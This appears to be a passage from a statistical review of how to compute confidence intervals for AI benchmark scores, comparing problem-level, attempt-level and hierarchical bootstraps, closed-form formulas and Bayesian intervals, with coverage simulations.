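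Wang illustrates this with 100 true-or-false questions, of which model A answers 50 correctly and model B answers 52. Both models are deterministic, so reruns never change either score, an attempt-level interval has zero width, and B's lead on these 100 questions is certain. But if each model's correct answers are scattered at random over the questions, A's score would vary between sets of 100 questions with a standard deviation of 5. A two-question lead is then no evidence that B is better at questions of this kind.

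The same applies to a training curve, which plots a model's benchmark score as training proceeds. Wang points out that each step uses the same questions, so a lucky choice of questions would favour the same model every time. If one model's curve stays above another's at every step, the steps are therefore not independent confirmations that it is better.

Data noise, which comes from the choice of problems, can be much larger than the noise from sampling attempts. Based on Gu and colleagues' figures for CRUXEval, an interval from resampling attempts would be less than a seventh as wide as one from resampling problems.

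Wang accepts that prediction noise is enough "if we only care about a specific set of questions", and gives two examples. One is a driving theory test whose questions are published in advance, so a learner needs to know only those answers. The other is a list of important open problems, where the goal is to solve those problems. Similarly, a company might keep a suite of tasks that its coding agent must handle before every release, and need to know how reliably the agent handles them.

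People who choose a model by its benchmark score are already assuming that it will do about as well on their own problems. Keeping the problems fixed leaves the uncertainty about that assumption out of the interval without making the assumption any safer. This is true even if, as defenders of the fixed benchmark can argue, a problem-level interval usually describes draws from an imaginary population.

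OpenAI explains in its April 2025 card that it runs many of its risk evaluations to understand "the model's ability to reason or solve problems". That ability extends beyond the test set, so the card's intervals are too narrow for this purpose. They would suit a rule that depended only on the model's true score on the listed problems.

Rerunning an agent on a fixed list of tasks doesn't measure how its score would vary with changes to the list, which can change between versions of a benchmark. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks, two of them because every model in the latest generation solved them in all five attempts. If an agent solves 34 of 68 tasks, including two that every model solves, removing those two lowers its score from 50% to 48.5% (32 of 66), even though the agent hasn't changed.

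Wang's measurements also partly support the fixed-benchmark view. When two models answer the same questions, much of the data noise cancels out of the difference between their scores, and Wang finds that prediction noise is usually larger than the data noise that remains. The objection is therefore most serious for an interval around one model's score.

### Saying which interval it is

Xu, Brown and colleagues (2026) label their intervals well in *PaintBench*, a benchmark of precise image editing. PaintBench has 20 types of edit, such as rotating or recolouring a shape, and a program generates 96 problems of each type from random seeds. The best model scores 17.1%, with an interval from 16.4% to 17.8%. Xu and colleagues resample the generated problems but treat the list of 20 types as "fixed (definitional)". They explain that the interval describes how much the average would change with a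 different draw of problems, not with a different choice of types.

A code benchmark needs the same kind of statement, because a "95% bootstrap interval" for model X could be either 0.45 to 0.65 or 0.31 to 0.79. A bare "±" is even more ambiguous, since it could also mean one standard error, which is about half the margin of a 95% interval. A short label is enough, such as "95% interval for these ten problems, from resampling four attempts per problem" or "95% interval for similar problems, from resampling the ten problems with all their attempts". Both intervals can be computed from the same 40 results, so a paper can report both without running the model again.

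## Resampling both problems and attempts

A benchmark score depends on chance in both the choice of problems and the model's answers, so resampling both seems to account for all the uncertainty. It also seems to follow Hesterberg's rule that resampling should imitate how the data arose, since someone picked the problems and the model then attempted each one several times.

The two-level, or hierarchical, bootstrap resamples both problems and attempts. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* uses it, and *GraSP* (2026), a study of how AI agents combine skills, justifies a variant by citing "two nested sources of variation". But for an average such as pass@1, the standard version gives an interval that is too wide, sometimes by very little and sometimes by a third. For pass@k, it can also put the interval too low.

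### The procedure

Each replicate draws whole problems, then redraws the samples inside every drawn problem.

```
repeat B times:
    draw N problem numbers from 1..N, with replacement
    for each drawn problem i:
        draw K results from problem i's own K results, with replacement
        rate = passes drawn / K
    replicate score = mean of the N rates

sort the B replicate scores
report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles
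```

Suppose a replicate for model X draws the same problems as in the earlier example (3, 3, 7, 10, 1, 5, 8, 2, 10 and 6), which score 0.575 with their original results. Redrawing the samples might give 4, 4, 0, 0, 4, 2, 2, 4, 0 and 1 passes, for a score of 21/40 = 0.525.

The same idea extends to data with more than two levels, such as repeated measurements on patients in several hospitals. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Applied Nonparametric Bootstrap with Hierarchical and Correlated Data* gives code that samples each level of such data in turn.

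### Counting the sampling noise twice

By the law of total variance, the variance of the replicate scores is the part due to drawing problems plus the part due to redrawing samples:

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-\bar y)^2+\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{K}$$

Here p̂_i is the observed pass rate on problem i and ȳ is the score. The left-hand term is the variance from the problem-level bootstrap, and the right-hand term is the variance from the attempt-level bootstrap. For model X they are 0.01475 and 0.0025, so the standard error is √0.01725 = 0.131, compared with 0.121 from resampling problems alone. The interval widens from 0.31–0.79 to 0.29–0.81.

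The extra width is a mistake, because the left-hand term already includes the sampling noise and the right-hand term adds most of it again.

In the earlier example of ten equally hard problems, where all the variation is sampling noise, the two-level bootstrap raises the standard error from about 0.079 to about 0.104.

In general, the excess depends on K and on the intraclass correlation, ρ. Take the total variance of a single sample as 1 and leave out the division by N, which affects everything equally. The problem-level variance is then

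$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}$$

and redrawing the samples adds, on average,

$$\frac{(1-\rho)(K-1)}{K^2}$$

This is the sampling noise, (1 − ρ)/K, multiplied by (K − 1)/K, the factor by which the attempt-level bootstrap underestimates it. The table shows how much wider the interval becomes.

| ρ | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| 0.025 | 21% | 31% | 28% |
| 0.3 | 13% | 12% | 5% |
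| 0.6 | 6% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 1% | 0.3% |

Indeed's simulations of a labelling task, with a ρ of about 0.025, provide a check on the formula. The formula predicts intervals that are 21%, 27% and 31% wider with two, three and five runs per input, and the simulated intervals were 22%, 27% and 31% wider. With five runs, they contained the true score about 99% of the time instead of 95%. Discarding about two fifths of the problems would widen the problem-level bootstrap's interval by the same 31%.

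Few code benchmarks are likely to have an excess that large. Wynter's code-repair runs imply a ρ of about 0.6, which puts the excess with five samples under 5%. The choice between the two methods matters most when a model's pass rate is similar on every problem, and little when the model nearly always solves some problems and nearly always fails others.

A programming shortcut can make the excess larger. *Semantic Apertures* (2026), a study of image recognition, redraws the observations in each category once per replicate and reuses the same average if the replicate draws that category twice. The sampling error in that average then counts twice, which nearly doubles the added variance. For model X, the standard error would rise to 0.140, which is 15% above the problem-level figure instead of 8%. A two-level bootstrap should therefore redraw a problem's samples each time it draws that problem.

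### What statisticians found

In *Bootstrapping clustered data*, Field and Welsh (2007) compared bootstraps for observations that come in groups. Resampling whole groups gave consistent variance estimates, ones that converge to the right value, under both of the statistical models they considered. One was the random-effects model, in which each observation is the sum of an overall mean, an effect shared by its group, and individual noise. Repeated samples on benchmark problems have this structure. Indeed reports that Field and Welsh found the two-stage bootstrap has "excess variation" and performs worse than the other methods they studied.

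Taking more samples per problem removes the excess unless ρ is 0. Adding problems doesn't remove it, because both terms in the variance formula are inversely proportional to N.

Field and Welsh also concluded that the distribution of the resampled observations is not much use for judging whether a bootstrap is consistent. This weakens the intuitive case for two levels. A two-level replicate looks more like a fresh study because the results on each problem change, but the bootstrap is meant to reproduce the spread of the score. Hesterberg's rule still works if each draw takes a problem together with the model's results on it.

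Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, reach the same result for face verification, where software decides whether two photographs show the same person. They show that the two-level bootstrap may overstate the variance of the false rejection rate, which is the share of same-person pairs that the software wrongly rejects. These pairs are grouped by person, much as samples are grouped by problem.

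Researchers had adopted the second level because resampling people gave intervals that were too narrow for false acceptances, where the software mistakes two different people for the same person. Each of those comparisons involves two people, so it doesn't belong to a single group. Fogliato and colleagues found that the two-level intervals were still too narrow for false acceptances, so resampling at a lower level is a poor way to correct for dependence that the upper level misses.

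Their algebra shows that resampling whole groups understates the variance by a factor of (N − 1)/N. Multiplying the problem-level standard error by √(N/(N − 1)) corrects this directly. For model X, the correction raises the standard error from 0.121 to 0.128, which is closer to the two-level 0.131. This is one argument for the two-level method on very small benchmarks, but the agreement is a coincidence. With 100 problems and the same mix of results, the shortfall from resampling whole groups is only 0.5% of the standard error, while the two-level excess is still about 8%.

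### Choosing the level to resample

In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta (2026) make the strongest recent case for resampling several levels. They test agents on 15 imitation phone apps with 387 scenarios, which are task templates such as sending someone a payment. They vary each scenario's data, visual theme and starting screen, and run the agent repeatedly on each configuration. They then resample scenarios, configurations and runs, but treat the apps as fixed because they chose them deliberately.

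D'Oro and colleagues argue from simulations that all of these levels are necessary. Resampling only the runs gave intervals that were far too narrow, and coverage reached 95% only when they also resampled scenarios. This is good evidence against using the attempt-level bootstrap to generalize to new scenarios. It is little evidence on whether the lower levels are needed once scenarios are included, because they added levels from the bottom up and did not report resampling scenarios alone.

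Their simulation settings suggest that resampling scenarios alone would have been nearly enough. True success rates varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of about 0.25. Each scenario's observed rate was an average over 81 runs, so sampling noise added a standard deviation of at most about 0.06. Resampling scenarios with all their runs would capture both sources of variation. For nested data like these, a simple rule is to resample the highest level that could have come out differently and keep everything below it intact.

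Drawing the levels in the wrong order can make the interval too narrow. *GraSP* compares two methods over three complete runs of the same tasks. Each replicate draws three runs with replacement, then draws tasks within each drawn run. This description implies that every run gets its own draw of tasks, in which case an easy set in one run can offset a hard set in another. That could not happen in the real experiment, because all three runs shared the same tasks. If model X's four samples per problem were treated as four runs, this order would give a standard error of about 0.09, a quarter below the problem-level figure. Drawing one list of tasks per replicate and using it for every run avoids the error.

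### METR's time horizons

The best-known hierarchical bootstrap in AI evaluation belongs to METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. They ran each agent about eight times on each of 170 tasks and fitted the curve

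$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the exponent is 0 and p is one half, so h is the time horizon. Some tasks come in families of similar tasks, and a task from a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 therefore counts four times as much as a single task, instead of 16 times.

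To get an interval, Kwa and colleagues draw families, then tasks within each drawn family, then runs within each drawn task, and refit the curve. They repeat this 10,000 times. METR's (2026) review of its modelling choices describes the same three levels of resampling for a larger suite of about 230 tasks in 80 families, with the weights recomputed for every replicate.

Unlike a simple mean, the time horizon depends on which tasks a model passes as well as how many. METR shows this by altering Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passes every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better, yet the estimated horizon falls from 12 hours to 9. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

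A statistic like this has no short variance formula, which is a good reason to bootstrap it. The intervals can also be lopsided. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper limit is 4.2 times the estimate, while the estimate is 2.7 times the lower limit.

The formula for the excess is exact only for means, so it is a rough guide here. Redrawing the runs probably adds little. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed another third. Redrawing its runs can't change the result on any of those tasks.

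Redrawing tasks within families may widen the interval more, since a family's results already reflect the differences between its tasks. If every family had three tasks, and pass rates varied as much within families as between them, this step would make the interval for a mean about 8% wider. METR already reports much larger uncertainty from the selection of tasks, often a factor of two in each direction.

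### The trap with pass@k

With pass@k, the two-level bootstrap has the same downward shift as the attempt-level bootstrap. For a problem with one pass in four samples, the counting formula gives a pass@2 of 0.5, but the replicates average 0.4375, which is the value given by the shortcut that Chen and colleagues reject.

The loss comes from duplicates. Any two programs in the redrawn set are copies of the same original with probability 1/4. Two copies count as a single try, which passes with probability 0.25, while two different programs include the passing one with probability 0.5. The average is therefore 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.4375.

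Model X's pass@2 across all ten problems is 0.683, but the two-level replicates centre on 0.65. Its pass@4 is 0.80, and the replicates centre on 0.73. With ten problems, the interval is wide enough to include the reported score despite this shift. Adding problems narrows the interval without moving its centre, so with 1,000 problems and the same mix of results, the interval for pass@2 would run from about 0.624 to 0.676 and exclude the reported score.

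The problem-level bootstrap avoids the shift because each problem keeps its original pass@k estimate. Its replicates for model X centre on 0.683, and an interval of ±1.96 standard errors runs from 0.44 to 0.93.

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), which studies how to divide attempts between temperature settings, resamples questions in this way for its pass@k scores. For each replicate, the program only has to count how often each question is drawn, multiply each count by that question's score and add the products. One matrix multiplication does this for all replicates at once, which is much faster than building each resampled data set in a loop.

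## Using a formula or a Bayesian interval instead

For a plain average such as pass@1, a one-line formula gives nearly the same interval without any replicates. Miller therefore calls bootstrapping "unnecessary unless a complicated sampling scheme or estimator is being used". Efron would probably agree. Wang notes that in 1986 Efron and Robert Tibshirani gave the standard error of a mean as their example of a problem that doesn't need the bootstrap.

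### The formula for a mean

Write ȳ_i for the pass rate on problem i and ȳ for the score. Miller's standard error and 95% interval are

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\bar y_i-\bar y)^2},\qquad \bar y\pm1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$$

The 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution.

The problem-level bootstrap gives almost the same standard error as Miller's formula. A single draw from the pool of N pass rates has mean ȳ and variance Σ(ȳ_i − ȳ)²/N. A replicate score averages N independent draws, so its variance is Σ(ȳ_i − ȳ)²/N². Miller's formula has N(N − 1) in place of N², so the bootstrap standard error is √((N − 1)/N) times Miller's.

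For model X, the bootstrap gives a standard error of 0.121, which is √0.9 times the formula's 0.128. Miller's interval runs from 0.30 to 0.80. In Indeed's simulations with 200 inputs and five runs each, the average interval width was 0.0592 for the bootstrap and 0.0594 for the formula.

A common formula for the standard error, √(ȳ(1 − ȳ)/N), is correct only if every problem has a single pass/fail result. With several samples per problem, the pass rates are fractions, which vary less than zeros and ones, so the formula's result is too large (0.157 for model X). Miller found this error in the report on Meta's Llama 3 models, which applied the formula to fractional scores.

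With few problems, 1.96 is also too small, because the standard error is only a rough estimate. The usual remedy is to take the multiplier from Student's t-distribution instead. For ten problems it is 2.26, which widens model X's interval to 0.26–0.84. Hesterberg notes that this multiplier is exact only for normally distributed data, but finds that it helps in practice.

### One result per problem

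In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to using either the normal formula or the bootstrap on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred problems, because both produced intervals that were too narrow in their simulations. They recommend two replacements when each problem has a single pass/fail result.

The Wilson interval changes where the standard error comes from. The normal formula uses the observed pass rate p̂ to calculate it. Wilson instead keeps every candidate true rate θ that lies close enough to p̂, judged by the standard error that θ itself would produce:

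$$|\hat p-\theta|\le z\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{N}},\qquad z=1.96$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in θ, and its two solutions are the limits:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2N}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}+\frac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{N}}$$

The Bayesian replacement starts from a prior that treats every true pass rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After c passes on N problems, the updated distribution (the posterior) is

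$$\theta\sim\mathrm{Beta}(1+c,\;1+N-c)$$

and its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles form a 95% credible interval. Given the prior, the true rate lies in that interval with 95% probability, which is the reading that people mistakenly give to confidence intervals.

| Passes on ten problems | Normal formula | Wilson | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.28 to 0.92 | 0.31 to 0.83 | 0.31 to 0.83 |
| 9 | 0.70 to 1.10 | 0.60 to 0.98 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
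| 10 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.00 |

With ten passes out of ten, the bootstrap also gives an interval of zero width. Bowyer and colleagues show this happening with real results from the 15 problems of a 2025 mathematics contest, where the normal and bootstrap error bars both had zero width for some models.

They accept that the normal formula is usually adequate when its assumptions hold. But they argue that nobody can say in advance how many problems are enough, and that Wilson and Beta intervals take no more work. That seems right for single pass/fail results, since either interval needs only a line or two of code.

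### Several samples per problem

Both replacements assume N independent results, so an analyst can't apply them to all NK samples. Pooling model X's 22 passes in 40 samples gives a Wilson interval of 0.40 to 0.69. Like the pooled standard error, this interval is too narrow for estimating the pass rate on new problems and too wide for estimating it on the same ten.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors by running 16 models five times on each of 99 recent LeetCode problems. For the typical model, the pooled Wilson interval was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. The first figure is slightly high because it comes from a comparison with a two-level bootstrap, whose second level adds about 2.5% to the width at the paper's median intraclass correlation of 0.744. Without that addition, the factor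 is 2.0.

For the fixed set, the bootstrap's variance formula replaces attempt-level resampling. With the K/(K − 1) correction, the formula gives model X the same standard error as before, 0.058.

For new problems, Bowyer and colleagues offer a hierarchical Beta model. They designed it for groups of related questions, such as several about one reading passage, but repeated samples on a problem have the same structure. If c_i of the K samples on problem i pass, the model is

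$$\theta\sim\mathrm{Beta}(1,1),\quad d\sim\mathrm{Gamma}(1,1)$$

$$p_i\sim\mathrm{Beta}(d\theta,\;d(1-\theta)),\quad c_i\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(K,p_i)$$

Here θ is the average pass rate over all possible problems, p_i is the true pass rate on problem i, and d sets how similar the pass rates are across problems. The intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + d), so a small d means the model nearly always solves some problems and nearly always fails others.

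Averaging over the unknown p_i gives the probability of each count:

$$P(c_i)=\binom{K}{c_i}\frac{B(c_i+d\theta,\;K-c_i+d(1-\theta))}{B(d\theta,\;d(1-\theta))}$$

where B is the beta function. To get an interval, a program draws thousands of pairs (θ, d) from the priors and weights each pair by the product of these probabilities over the N problems. It then resamples the pairs in proportion to their weights and reads off the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of θ.

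The drawback is that this method assumes true pass rates follow a Beta distribution. A Beta distribution can put most of its mass near 0 and 1, which suits code generation. In Zhou and colleagues' data, about 80% of problems had five passes or five failures. But they warn that this kind of fit is sensitive when the rates are so polarised.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler Bayesian method for a fixed set of problems. Each problem's pass rate gets its own uniform prior, and exact formulas give the posterior mean and standard deviation of the average pass rate over the N problems. For model X these are 0.533 and 0.051, so the interval is 0.43 to 0.63. Problems with four passes out of four contribute some uncertainty to this interval, whereas they contribute none in the attempt-level bootstrap.

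The separate priors also pull every problem's estimated pass rate towards 0.5, and adding problems doesn't reduce this effect. A model that passed all four samples on each of 1,000 problems would get a posterior mean of 0.83 and an interval of 0.82 to 0.84, far below its observed score of 1. Hariri and colleagues, whose main purpose is ranking, prove that rankings are unaffected if every model has the same K. However, their interval around a score needs many samples per problem. The hierarchical model largely avoids this problem because it estimates the spread of pass rates from the data.

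### What the bootstrap handles without new algebra

Indeed replies to Miller that "unnecessary does not mean inappropriate". Its engineers recommend both methods, but prefer the bootstrap if a team wants only one, because the same procedure works when the metric or the number of runs changes. Their example is Cohen's κ, which measures agreement between two sets of labels after allowing for chance. Statisticians published a standard error for it in 1969, but Indeed knows of no clean way to extend it to several runs per input, while the bootstrap needed no changes.

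Miller's formula works for pass@k, although Hariri and colleagues write that the variance of pass@k has no closed form, and Bowyer and colleagues were unsure how to build a non-Bayesian interval for it. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) defines pass@k and several variants as a score for each problem, averaged over problems, so the formula applies directly to the N scores. For model X's pass@2 of 0.683, it gives a standard error of 0.130 and an interval of 0.43 to 0.94, compared with 0.44 to 0.93 from the problem-level bootstrap. *CodeLift* could have replaced its 20,000 replicates with this formula, applied to the difference between the two models on each issue.

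A formula can also work when the data for a bootstrap no longer exist. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), a study of grading by a language-model judge, compares pass@32 between two runs, but the judge's verdicts on individual questions in the first run were lost. Each question in that run had 32 samples, so its pass@32 result was either yes or no, and the overall score was enough to calculate the variance.

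The bootstrap has a real advantage with ratios. Conditional recovery, the share of first-round failures that a model later fixes, is one: if u_i is the number of fixes on task i and v_i the number of failures, the score is r = Σu_i/Σv_i. Its denominator changes with the choice of tasks, so Miller's formula doesn't apply. The delta method, which approximates a curved function by a straight line, gives

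$$\mathrm{SE}(r)\approx\frac{1}{\sum v_i}\sqrt{\frac{N}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(u_i-r\,v_i)^2}$$

Deriving a formula for one score is manageable, but a different score needs a different derivation. With the bootstrap, the analyst only changes the line of code that computes the score. Hesterberg describes a case at Google in which analysts could in theory have used a formula for the effect of advertisements. They bootstrapped instead because the formula would have needed updating with every change to the model.

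Whether a simple formula works for speedups, which compare a program's running time before and after a model optimises it, depends on how they are summarised. A geometric mean is an ordinary mean of logarithms, so the analyst can apply the formula to the logs and convert the limits back. An average over only the solved problems is a ratio, since the number solved varies. A median has no comparably simple formula, but it is also hard to bootstrap because, with an odd number of problems, every replicate median is one of the observed values. Hesterberg finds the resulting distribution a poor guide to the true one in small samples, although the percentile interval is "not bad". The bootstrap fails altogether for a maximum, such as the largest speedup on any problem.

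Bayesian methods can also work for any combined score. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives each prompt its own Beta posterior and carries the uncertainty through to the score. Like Hariri and colleagues' method, it treats the prompts as fixed.

### Corrected bootstrap intervals

Several bootstrap intervals improve on the percentile interval. The simplest is Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval, which corrects for the missing factor of √((N − 1)/N) and for using 1.96 instead of the t multiplier. Together, these two errors make a percentile interval about 18% too narrow with ten problems. The expanded interval corrects them by using more extreme percentiles, the 0.86th and 99.14th with ten problems or the 2.26th and 97.74th with 80.

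The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, shifts the percentiles to correct for bias and skewness. In place of 2.5% and 97.5%, it uses

$$\Phi\left(z_0+\frac{z_0+z}{1-a(z_0+z)}\right),\qquad z=-1.96\ \text{and}\ 1.96$$

where Φ turns a standard normal value into a probability. The bias term z₀ comes from the share of replicates below the observed score, and is 0 if that share is half. The acceleration a measures how the standard error changes with the true score, and the program estimates it by leaving out one problem at a time.

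For model X, z₀ and a are both about −0.009, so the percentiles move only to roughly 2.2 and 97.2. The larger fault here is that the interval is too narrow, which the expanded interval corrects but BCa does not. One paper found no measurable benefit from BCa for accuracy and a small one for κ. It also cautions that the estimates of z₀ and a are noisiest with few inputs and skewed data, which is when the correction matters most.

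The bootstrap t replaces the 1.96 with values estimated from the replicates. For each replicate, the program subtracts the observed score from the replicate score and divides the difference by the replicate's own standard error. If q_low and q_high are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these ratios, the interval runs from ȳ − q_high × SE to ȳ − q_low × SE. This corrects for skewness, narrowness and uncertainty in the standard error, and it did best overall in Hesterberg's comparison. If the score has no standard-error formula, each replicate needs its own bootstrap, so using 1,000 replicates at both levels requires about a million data sets.

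The bootstrap-t interval suits continuous measurements such as running times better than a handful of pass/fail results. If a model passes nine of ten problems, about 35% of bootstrap replicates leave out the one failure. Those replicates have a standard error of zero, so the bootstrap-t ratio, which divides by the standard error, is undefined. Wilson and Beta intervals are most useful when every problem has the same result, because no correction to the bootstrap helps in that case.

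### Which scores need resampling

Most headline scores on code benchmarks are means over problems and don't need the bootstrap. Bootstrapping is mainly useful for ratios, medians and fitted quantities such as METR's time horizon.

Some questions can't be answered with either approach. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) shows that when k is far above the number of samples drawn, the data support only a lower bound on pass@k. If a model fails a problem in all four samples, its true pass rate might be 0, which gives a pass@1000 of 0, or 0.01, which gives a pass@1000 of almost 1. The data also support only a lower bound on the share of problems that a model could ever solve.

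| Score | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| pass@1, or pass@k with k no larger than K | Miller's formula on the N problem scores |
| One pass/fail result on each of a few problems | Wilson or Beta |
| Geometric-mean speedup over all problems | Miller's formula on the logarithms |
| Weighted average of separate benchmarks | Square root of the summed squares of weight × standard error |
| Conditional recovery, or average speedup on solved problems | Bootstrap, or a delta-method formula |
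| Median speedup, or a fitted time horizon | Bootstrap, with caution for medians of few problems |
| Largest speedup on any problem | Not the ordinary bootstrap |
| pass@k with k far above K | A lower bound only |

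## Whether the intervals contain the true score as often as claimed

In the published simulations, problem-level intervals have close to 95% coverage when a benchmark has about 100 problems or more and the score isn't near 0% or 100%. With a dozen problems, coverage falls to about 91%. With very few problems and a score near either extreme, it can fall below 50%.

### Benchmarks with about 100 problems or more

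Engineers at Indeed simulated a model that sorts inputs into four categories and gets 70% of them right. For each combination of settings, they generated 2,000 data sets and drew 5,000 bootstrap replicates from each. Each data set had 100, 200 or 400 inputs, which correspond to benchmark problems, and up to five runs per input. With two or more runs per input, the problem-level bootstrap's intervals contained the true score between 94.8% and 95.8% of the time. A coverage estimate from 2,000 data sets has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so all of these results are consistent with 95% coverage. The two-level bootstrap counts sampling noise twice, which makes its intervals too wide, and they contained the true score between 98.7% and 99.3% of the time.

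The problem-level bootstrap did slightly worse on Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance. Its intervals contained the true κ 93.9% of the time with 100 inputs and five runs, and 95.4% of the time with 400 inputs. Scores that aren't simple averages may therefore need more problems.

Indeed also tested a method that resamples inputs but uses one randomly chosen run each time it draws an input. Each replicate then has the noise of a single-run score, which doesn't match a reported score that averages all the runs, even if the product will call the model once per input. With five runs, the intervals were more than twice as wide as necessary and coverage was 100%. The excess would be smaller on a typical code benchmark. At a ρ of 0.75, the variance formula implies intervals about 12% too wide and coverage of about 97%.

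Another method replaced each input's runs with their most common answer before resampling. With 200 inputs, coverage was 6.7% for three runs and zero for five. The method fails because it estimates a different quantity. If every run is right with probability 0.7, the chance that at least two of three are right is

$$0.7^3+3\times0.7^2\times0.3=0.784$$

The intervals therefore surround a value near 0.78 instead of 0.70, and adding inputs only narrows them around the wrong value. An analyst would make the same mistake on a code benchmark by counting a problem as solved when most of its samples pass, then reporting the fraction solved as pass@1.

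The main limit of this simulation is its low ρ of about 0.025, since code benchmarks usually have much larger differences between problems. Zhou and colleagues covered higher values of ρ by simulating results for three of the models they had run on LeetCode problems. For each model, they generated 1,000 data sets with 99 problems and five samples per problem, drawing the true pass rates from a Beta distribution fitted to that model's results.

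The table gives coverage in per cent for nominal 95% intervals. The column for ρ = 0.025 comes from Indeed's simulation with 200 inputs and five runs, and the others come from the LeetCode simulation.

| Method and target | ρ = 0.025 | ρ = 0.59 | ρ = 0.76 | ρ = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-level bootstrap, new problems | 95.2 | 93.5 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Two-level bootstrap, new problems | 98.9 | 94.9 | 95.6 | 95.2 |
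| Normal formula on problem pass rates, new problems | 94.7 | 92.7 | 94.7 | 94.9 |
| Wilson on all samples pooled, new problems | – | 71.5 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
| Attempt-level bootstrap, new problems | – | 45.5 | 31.8 | 10.8 |
| Attempt-level bootstrap, same problems | – | 90.5 | 89.7 | 86.3 |

The problem-level bootstrap does well across the whole range of ρ. The two-level bootstrap's coverage falls from 99% to about 95% as ρ rises, because it counts sampling noise twice and there is less of that noise at higher ρ. Zhou and colleagues chose the two-level version for their intervals and note that its extra width, between 0.3% and 4.8% in their simulations, roughly offsets the slight narrowness of a percentile interval with 99 problems. Their coverage estimates have a standard error of about 0.7 points, so most of the differences between the two bootstraps could be noise.

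The bottom two rows show that coverage depends heavily on which average the interval is meant to contain. An attempt-level interval for the model with a ρ of 0.96 contains the average for new problems only about one time in nine. Even for the same 99 problems, its coverage is too low. The (K − 1)/K shortfall in its variance explains a drop to about 92%. Correcting for that shortfall and using a normal interval raised coverage to between 91.3% and 94.5%, with the lowest figure at the highest ρ. At that ρ, nearly every problem has five passes or five failures, so the variance estimate depends on the few problems with mixed results.

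### Benchmarks with few problems

A percentile interval for an average is too narrow when N is small, because it omits the √((N − 1)/N) correction and in effect uses 1.96 instead of the t multiplier. If the problem-level pass rates followed a normal distribution, its coverage could be calculated from Student's t-distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom:

$$P\left(|t_{N-1}|\le1.96\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N}}\right)$$

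| Problems (N) | 5 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of a 95% percentile interval | 85% | 90% | 91% | 92% | 93% | 94% | 95% |

The calculation agrees well with simulations of realistic data, even though pass rates don't follow a normal distribution. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, has 12 to 15 cases in its main comparisons. A simulation matched to the sizes and success rates of those cases gave coverage of 91% with 12 cases and 92% with 15. Using the t multiplier removed most of the error, raising coverage to between 93% and 95%, and made the intervals for the benchmark's real results only one to three points wider at each end.

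Bowyer and colleagues object that t intervals are too wide to be useful. In their simulated comparisons of two models, the widths exceeded 1 on the smallest data sets, although a success rate must lie between 0 and 1. The objection is sound for three problems, where the t multiplier is 4.30, but with 12 problems the multiplier is 2.20 and the added width is modest.

A simulation of grouped data seems at first to favour the two-level bootstrap on small benchmarks. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated a program that classifies texts written by 5 to 50 people. Its average accuracy was 90%, and ρ was about 0.1. Each person corresponds to a problem, and each text to a sample. With about 30 texts per person, resampling whole people gave coverage below 90% when there were fewer than 20 people, and coverage never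 reached 95%.

With 20 people, intervals from a modified version of this bootstrap contained the true value 91.7% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the two-level bootstrap with the same modification. When people wrote only about three texts each, the two-level intervals were too wide. Anglin therefore recommends the two-level method when each person contributes many texts, and resampling whole people when each contributes few.

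The variance formulas suggest that the two-level method succeeded by coincidence. With ρ = 0.11 and 30 texts per person, resampling texts as well as people makes an interval about 10% wider. A percentile interval based on 20 people needs to be about 10% wider to reach 95% coverage, so the two errors cancel. With three texts per person, the extra width is about 22%, which is too much.

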